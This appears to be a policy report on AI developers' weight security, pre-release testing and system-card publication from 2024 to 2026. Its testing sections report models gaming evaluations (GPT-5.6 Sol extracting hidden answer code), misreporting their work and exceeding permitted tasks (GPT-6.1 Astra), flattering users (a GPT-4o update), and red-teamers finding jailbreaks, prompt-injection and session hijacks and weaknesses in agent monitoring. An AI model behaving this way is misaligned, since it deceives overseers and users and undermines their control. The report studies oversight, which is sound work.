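Anthropic's policy requires the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard for models that cross certain capability thresholds, above all for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's log of policy changes shows that it added a higher threshold in March 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state would need more than ASL-3.

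Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, gives a second-hand account of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's security plans in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He writes that DeepMind planned SL2 for models that bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". He found that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measure, benchmark or process for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo is arguing for a national programme to reach SL5, so he has a reason to stress the gaps. He also relies on version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework, which Google replaced in September 2025, so his account is evidence only of Google's position before then.

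If Nevo read version 2.0 correctly, the recommended security level was too low by RAND's scale. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations among the attackers that only SL3 and above should be able to stop, so a model whose main danger is mass-casualty terrorism would have had protection designed for weaker attackers. However, the recommended level is a minimum, and Google's actual security may be much better than its framework recommends.

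Nevo doesn't discuss Meta or xAI, whose commitments are in their own frameworks. Theft isn't an issue for Meta's open-weight models because the weights are public.

The most demanding recommendation concerns models that can do AI research. The draft SL5 standard, discussed below, is written mainly for a company close to fully automating its own research and development. According to the draft, such a model would be worth more for its research inside the company than for sales to customers. Rival states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it.

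### What developers say they have reached

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, though the name is easily confused with RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), half of the standard is meant to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights. The other half addresses misuse of the released product, largely through classifiers. Anthropic described the step as precautionary, since it was not sure that Opus 4 needed the standard and wanted to develop and test the protections before a model clearly did.

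In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned. Employees would get access to the weights only for a limited time, and only with a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Research tools would work without direct access to the weights. Fake model weights would serve as bait for intruders, and specialists would search the offices for listening devices. Several of these controls closely match RAND's SL3 measures, and Anthropic said that many were already in place. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that ASL-3 also limits outbound traffic, to prevent anyone from taking the entire weights. Anthropic had not yet made these limits low enough to make it very hard to finish a theft undetected, but it expected to do so.

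On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed what the standard covers by amending a footnote, and called it a minor revision. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a capable government, willingly or under pressure. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, including those who act on their own.

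The small edit made a substantial change. RAND designed SL3 to protect against insiders as well as criminal gangs, and its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Insiders can also do damage without access to weights. In *Security*, a talk given a week after the Opus 4 launch, Thiergart (2025) recalled an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

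Protection against sophisticated insiders is best labelled "withdrawn", because the earlier wording implied it and Anthropic dropped it just before the standard took effect. The evidence is strong because it comes from the company's own log. The log does not show whether Anthropic met the stricter wording, perhaps with temporary measures it did not want to keep up, so that question stays "undisclosed". Anthropic stopped claiming that its defences would hold against the most skilled employees, which is more honest than making a claim it could not support. It still defended itself against insiders. The October plan included an insider-threat programme and simulated insider attacks, and nothing in the log suggests that Anthropic abandoned them.

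Outsiders' estimates are much vaguer. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group preparing the industry for SL5, said in a talk on 30 May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were "somewhere around just finishing SL2" and moving solidly to SL3. She added that a few very advanced ones might have begun on SL4 and that some seemed much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. Her estimate deserves some weight because she talks to these companies regularly, but she didn't say which company was at which level, and the estimate is now well over a year old.

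Thiergart also said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND rules this out from SL2 onwards, so any laboratory that allowed it in May 2025 had not fully met SL2, whatever other measures it had installed. Moving the files to a server is among the cheapest security measures, so failing to do it would be a clearer lapse than lacking a specialised SL4 device. She did not name the laboratories, so nobody can attribute the lapse to a particular developer.

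Anthropic explained that it kept its list of controls general to avoid compromising its defences, and RAND accepts that companies hold security information they can't responsibly share. This justifies withholding floor plans, software versions and the location of the fake weights, but not the security level a company aims for, the classes of attacker it excludes or the name of whoever checked the result. Disclosing those facts would help an attacker little. Anthropic's footnote shows that a company can publish the limits of its protection without the details.

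In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and introduced Risk Reports on its deployed models. In April, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external review of those reports. Whether a reviewer can examine weight security will depend on what the reports cover.

Without such checks, outsiders learn of a failure mainly through a leak, a whistleblower or the company's own admission. A lack of reported breaches is weak evidence of good security, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of this kind stay hidden for years. The right label for most developers is therefore "undisclosed".

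### The draft SL5 standard and the cost of starting late

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, started in March 2025 as a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within about six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to adopt SL5 now.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, dated March 2026 and posted in a public research archive in May. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published research, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though a listing does not imply endorsement. At least some of the people responsible for security at these companies therefore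 know what SL5 would involve.

Under the draft, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. For larger transfers, someone carries the data out on encrypted storage devices. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. Two cleared people must be present in the protected rooms at all times. The rooms follow the US government's construction rules for spaces where secret intelligence is handled, including shielding against escaping radio signals, and wireless devices are banned.

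This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing facilities, procuring hardware and building up an organisation's abilities, for example through a staff-vetting programme. Chips are the clearest example. An SL5 chip has to protect the model even when an attacker controls the computer around it, and according to this version, current commercial chips fall short. The manufacturer must build such features into the design before production, so a developer that asks for them after the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation, however much money it offers.

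Starting late on most of the measures covered so far does little more than delay them. A company can issue login keys this month, for example. With SL5, a developer can fall behind years before it owns a model that needs the protection. If it expects to automate its research in 2028, as Thiergart and colleagues report of OpenAI, and suitable chips and buildings take three years, it would have had to order them in 2025. The draft gives the lead time only as "years", so three is an assumption. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said the effort was already "probably about three years late". On its mission page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force considers it likely that automated AI research will arrive before SL5 on the present course.

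Such a delay can in principle be measured, because contracts with chip makers and the start of construction have dates. A developer could disclose those dates without helping a thief much. But neither RAND nor the draft sets a deadline, so no developer can be called late yet. A developer would be late if its own framework required SL5 for a capability and it forecast reaching that capability before it could finish building the protection. Until then, critics can fairly call the delay imprudent, but not a broken promise.

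Developers can also reply that they can't reach SL5 alone. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks could ever be enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, since a company can't use a government's investigative powers. Nevo thinks a highly secure data centre is unlikely without government support and proposes state-owned facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. He adds that a company that invests heavily by itself falls behind competitors that don't, while other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

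Tighter security also slows research. Thiergart, who wants SL5, said that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity in the industry. She also said American security clearances are too slow for the industry. The draft leaves open whether companies could still train one model across several sites under its rules.

Protecting secrets other than the weights would be even more disruptive. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's security levels to the techniques behind the models, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They expect the upper levels to include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. But they say companies can probably begin work on the first three levels today, and they advise any company that may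 one day need the highest levels to plan now for the measures that take a long time to put in place.

These objections explain why no developer should be expected to run at SL5 today, but they are much weaker reasons for not preparing. A company can tell a chip maker which features it will want in 2029, or choose a building site that it could later shield, without a security clearance.

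## Testing models before release

Developers rely mainly on tests of what a model can do to decide how closely to guard it and which safeguards to put on the product. When a test misses a dangerous ability, the developer is likely to choose protections that are too weak.

Arguments over the largest developers' testing are about how long the tests lasted, which version of the model the testers had, whether outsiders took part, and whether a bad result could stop a release. Critics rarely accuse these developers of running no tests at all.

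### What a sound test involves and how long it takes

Automated tests are the quickest kind. Software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) completed 122 runs of cyber tests on AI agents in four days, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

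A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The model may have refused the task, lacked a suitable tool or had too few attempts. Testers therefore have to draw out its full ability, which they call elicitation. They ask for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and for access with the classifiers switched off. They write software that lets the model run code and correct its mistakes, and they may fine-tune it on relevant material. This takes time and computing power. AISI warned that lower-budget cyber tests may understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build the supporting software or rerun failed tests, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI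 Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

In expert red-teaming, specialists look for dangers that no fixed test covers. A skilled team may find a serious weakness in hours, but a thorough search takes weeks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

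Trials with human participants are the most direct way to measure whether a model helps an attacker. One group works on a harmful task with the model, a second group has only the internet, and experts grade both groups' work. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the May 2025 system card. Recruiting participants and grading their plans take more time. A trial of laboratory work takes weeks because cells need time to grow.

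Third-party testers repeat some of this work and add their own tests. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest level, testers can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal calculations. At the highest level, they can inspect and change everything inside it. Testers with more access are less likely to miss something, but giving them that access creates more ways for secrets to leak and takes more of the developer's staff time.

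The final step is to repeat the important tests on the version customers will get. This is hard to combine with long tests, because the model keeps changing while they run. The sensible compromise is to start testing early on an intermediate version, known as a checkpoint, and rerun the decisive tests on the final one.

Charnock and colleagues interpret the EU's code of practice to mean that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers can do much of the work in parallel, so a reasonable minimum for a model with clearly new abilities is probably four weeks plus a few days for repeat tests. This estimate includes no time for fixes. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

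Smaller upgrades need less testing. METR relied partly on its earlier evaluation of GPT-5 when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compares the model with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already assessed. This reasoning is sound if the earlier tests were thorough and the developer has run enough new ones to show that the upgrade is small.

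Outside testers have often had much less than four weeks. Charnock and colleagues found that those who examined Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, before the code existed. By the time Sonnet 4.5 came out in September, Anthropic had signed the code and the EU's duties applied, so its short test is harder to defend and "partial" is the fair label. However, the Commission could not yet enforce the duties, and a standard for "most" evaluations allows exceptions.

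### GPT-4 in India and the launch of GPT-4o

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

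Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, so this admission makes the case much stronger. The right label is "late" because, by Microsoft's account, a review took place before the wider launch in early 2023. The model reached few users in India, but the board's job was to decide whether a model should be released to any users.

The evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is weaker. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. According to the paper's unnamed sources, staff received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. That reply makes a rushed schedule plausible, but OpenAI did run the tests and had not promised a minimum length for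 them, so the report doesn't establish that it skipped any particular test.

### The o3 dispute and the case for automation

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report drew on interviews with eight people familiar with the process, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. Testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months, while some testers of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, had less than a week. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

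The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair. In 2023, OpenAI said it had spent those six months making the model safer as well as testing it, and developers knew much less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from a typical release in 2025.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the newspaper's other two charges, which are more specific. OpenAI had committed to testing specially fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse such as building biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The second charge is that testers worked on checkpoints instead of the final versions, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

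OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automation had allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Three months later, OpenAI gave more detail in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), stating that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The longest continuous access any tester had was more than two weeks and at most three. This doesn't contradict the newspaper, since one tester may have had over two weeks while others had days. OpenAI's signed statement about o3 is better evidence of which versions were tested than a general complaint from a former employee. But even the longest test was shorter than the 20 business days in the EU code, which came out that summer. OpenAI answered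 the charge about fine-tuning least well. "Partial" fits that charge because the company argued that the test was optional and did not claim to have run it on the newer models.

Heidecke's argument about automation is right for some kinds of test. Software can run a thousand questions overnight, repeat each one to reduce the effect of chance, and try many variations on known tricks. Automation also makes it easy to repeat the fixed tests on the final version, so a developer that has automated its tests has little excuse for not doing so.

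Automation helps less with elicitation. Software can make the attempts, but only after someone has built the tools and debugged the tasks, which is the slow part. Scoring can also go wrong in ways that people notice only by reading the results carefully. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably, and METR concluded that none of its figures was robust. METR had access to the final version of the model, so an outdated checkpoint did not cause the problem.

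Automation can't make participants in a human trial work faster, and it is poor at finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testing also gets harder as models start to act on their own. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that wider tests of whole systems and groups of agents are "a mess," with many more sources of variation.

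Thorough outside work still took weeks in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and drew on an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March. In October METR reported that two people had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI combined automated tests with human red-teaming before the general release of GPT-5.6 and called the result its "most extensive evaluation period yet". OpenAI's decision to publicize the human work suggests that automation had not made it unnecessary. A developer can reasonably use automation to shorten the main tests of a minor upgrade to a few days, but not those of a model with new abilities.

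### When results changed the decision, and when they didn't

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said that its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

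This evidence is unusually good because it comes from the company and embarrasses it. It also weakens the argument for automation, because the update passed the automated tests and people noticed the fault. OpenAI had done red-teaming, but it gave precise measurements of the wrong things more weight than the testers' vague but correct doubts.

A year later, in April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own external testing campaigns confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly check that configuration, so the independent repeat was "partial". OpenAI may well have solved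 the problem, but the public has only the company's assurance that it did.

OpenAI shelved the launch of its flagship model GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The company announced the decision on 28 September 2026. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In some tests, the model misreported what it had done or went beyond its permitted task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

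Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would continue without permission.

OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, which a named executive explained. But the decision was easier than it might have been, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny for several incidents involving its agents, and a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a danger. The flattering GPT-4o, by contrast, had pleased the users who tried it before launch, and OpenAI would find the same decision harder with a dangerous model that customers loved.

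In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### Government testers' access since 2024

Leading developers agreed in 2023 to let Britain's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their models. AISI reported in February 2024 that pre-release testing had begun. In April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was uncertain whether it had shared any before, so its early record counts as "undisclosed".

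Access then improved. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI gave both governments' institutes early access to o3 in spring 2025.

Deeper access also produced useful results. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, American government testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. By combining them with other techniques, the testers could take control of a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI, which had helpful-only models and could read the safety monitor's reasoning, found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. In these cases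 testing took little time and improved the product.

xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing the model it was asked about. This report therefore classes the measure as "unused" at xAI, based on the company's own answer. Zhipu said it had commissioned such tests and reported more than three weeks of access, but it named no testers and wrote that it "intend[s]" to share the model, so its answer is weak evidence that the tests took place.

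Outside testers can also lose access they once had. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos in April 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined in September to give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release. American organisations did get access, so the model may still have been tested outside the company. Anthropic did not answer ITPro's questions, and its reasons are unknown. A British government spokesperson said that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

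No British law required Anthropic to share the model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation, eWeek reported. The EU code goes further by requiring companies that sign it to obtain independent outside evaluation. Its drafters discussed dropping this requirement but kept it in the final version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

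### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat fairly openly and found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But if a later model behaved better, METR would not be able to tell from a pre-release test, even with generous access, whether the model had improved or had learned to hide its faults. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

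In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. At the end of the month six companies, including Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), made a much looser commitment. They signed a voluntary White House document in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

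Anthropic has largely done what it pledged, at least with METR. Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They can't see users' data, legal matters or the design of the models. They also have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Elbadil's Arabic news report *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. METR will publish its own findings, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic may ask METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell readers that it has done so.

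METR is the only evaluator with this top level of access. Others, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, has drawn more criticism. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic called Accenture its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard that METR meets but Accenture doesn't.

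OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful actions. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour, and a longer study is intended for early 2027. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

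These are serious projects, and no law forced OpenAI to accept them. But they fall short of Altman's promise, as the blogger Zvi argues in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Each works within an agreed scope, and METR's is narrower than the one it had proposed. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House document, which they plausibly do, but they are a "partial" fulfilment of the September pledge.

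The terms for publication also vary. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, and OpenAI may request redactions only to protect confidential information. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues now feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

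## Publishing system cards on time

Embedded evaluators can see inside a company, but customers, researchers and legislators mostly depend on what the developer publishes, especially the system card. Once the tests are finished, a card takes little work because the developer only has to write up the results. But OpenAI, Google and xAI all released important models in 2025 without one.

### What a reader should be able to check

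The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 agreed on what such a report should contain. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the list, which includes safety evaluations (including those of dangerous capabilities, where it is responsible to disclose them), significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests of whether the model is fit for release. Some recent cards cover more. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also assessed users' wellbeing, the model's honesty and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends).

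Besides covering the right topics, a system card needs to include details of each important test: which version of the model was tested, whether the safeguards were on, what score would have worried the developer, and how earlier models scored. It also needs to identify the outside testers and describe what access they had. Readers can then compare the developer's conclusions with its own figures.

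In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that capped its models' dishonesty rate at 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. A week later it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose card gave a rate of 71.9%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI did not directly acknowledge exceeding its own limit. xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That argument is not very convincing, but outsiders could debate it only because xAI had published the rate.

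xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) concludes that the model, with its safeguards, poses no significantly greater risk than earlier generations. It also reports that attacks hiding malicious instructions in material the model reads succeeded 33% of the time, and that the model complied with 30% of harmful tasks involving tools. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the rates on the same two benchmarks were 2% and 14%. The newer card shows Grok 4's results beside the new ones in three of its four tables, but not in the table with these two tests. The test conditions may have differed, which would make the decline in safety smaller than it looks. Still, xAI should have explained the difference before it called the risk similar.

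### Missing, delayed and thin cards

Outsiders don't get the developer's evidence if it publishes no system card, and if it publishes one late, they lack that evidence during the weeks when they are deciding whether to use the model. A card may also come out on time but give too little detail for readers to see the evidence behind its conclusions.

A long model card can still leave out important safety information. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 28 pages, of which about eight deal with safety. Its stated primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. SpaceXAI describes the model's hazardous biological knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold", but the biology section doesn't give the threshold. Without safeguards, the model scored 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts score about 22%. SpaceXAI may have good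 reasons for its conclusion, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than guiding a novice through one, but readers can't tell from the card. The card is otherwise decent. Its results come from the final version of the model unless stated otherwise, and it gives separate figures for what the model can do and what it refuses to do.

Delays in the table start from the first day people outside the company could openly use the model. "By" before a date means the system card was first published on or before that date, and is used where the known date may be that of an update.

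| Model | Release | Card | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | Weeks later | Weeks | Nolan and Kahn give none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 (general release) | By 15 April 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025; longer report in late June | About 3 weeks; about 3 months for the longer report | Fuller report to come with the final version |
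| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card | "Not a frontier model" |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | At most 1 day | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | At most 42 days | None in the card |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | February 2026 | Same month | |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (public beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days | None in the card |
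| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | None in the card |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (restricted access) | By 13 October 2026 | At most 13 days | |

These are selected cases, so they can't show how often each developer is late. The research firm SemiAnalysis attempted a systematic count for nine Chinese developers, which The Indian Express summarises in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine of those had one by launch. Many of the 857 were presumably minor models that nobody would expect to have a full card.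 But SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. It gave no comparable figures for American companies and noted that the Chinese companies could have tested in private.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025, calling it experimental and saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a model card or answered the magazine's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

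The six-page card came out on 16 April. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and pointed out that it lacked important results, such as details of red-teaming to test whether the model would help with biological weapons. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to everyone.

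Google's statement of 2 April counts against the first explanation, although nobody outside the company could verify it. If the statement was true, Google already had results and chose not to publish them for three weeks. The company called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. A longer report appeared in late June.

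In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The activist group PauseAI published it. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports, the signatories objected to the delay and to a "minimal" card without substantive detail on outside evaluations. They asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model,
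- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release,
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the exact dates.

Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its promises, including those made in Seoul. It added that "U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" check its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The three-week delay was bad practice, but Google has a reasonable defence because neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing the results. The lawmakers' second request was for such a deadline.

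The defence is weaker on content. As Google advertised it, Gemini 2.5 Pro belonged to the class of models for which the company had promised the White House a report that included the results of adversarial testing. Google could properly withhold details that would help an attacker, but that doesn't justify omitting the results altogether. The April card is therefore correctly labelled "partial".

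Google handled the question about outside testers worst. At Seoul it had agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks. In April it did not answer a direct question about this, and in August it answered in one sentence. Google could have safely given the same answer in April, unless AISI had not yet done its tests. The August reply gives no dates, so this is possible.

### Grok 4 and its successors

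xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for customers of its Azure cloud service. Eight days later the model still had no card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The card that followed is marked "last updated" on 20 August, so the public waited between eight and 42 days.

During that time, the public did not know that Grok 4, with its safeguards removed, did much better than human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, or that xAI considered biology the area of highest concern. xAI had added filters to all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It judged the overall risk to be low, but biosecurity specialists could not examine that judgment until xAI published the card.

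Microsoft tested Grok 4 and found it less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly through Azure, with a higher risk of producing harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in its main test, even when testers used jailbreaks. Both findings can be true because xAI tested the model with protective instructions in place and Microsoft may have used different ones. Customers who had only xAI's card would not have known that the safeguards could perform much worse in another company's tests.

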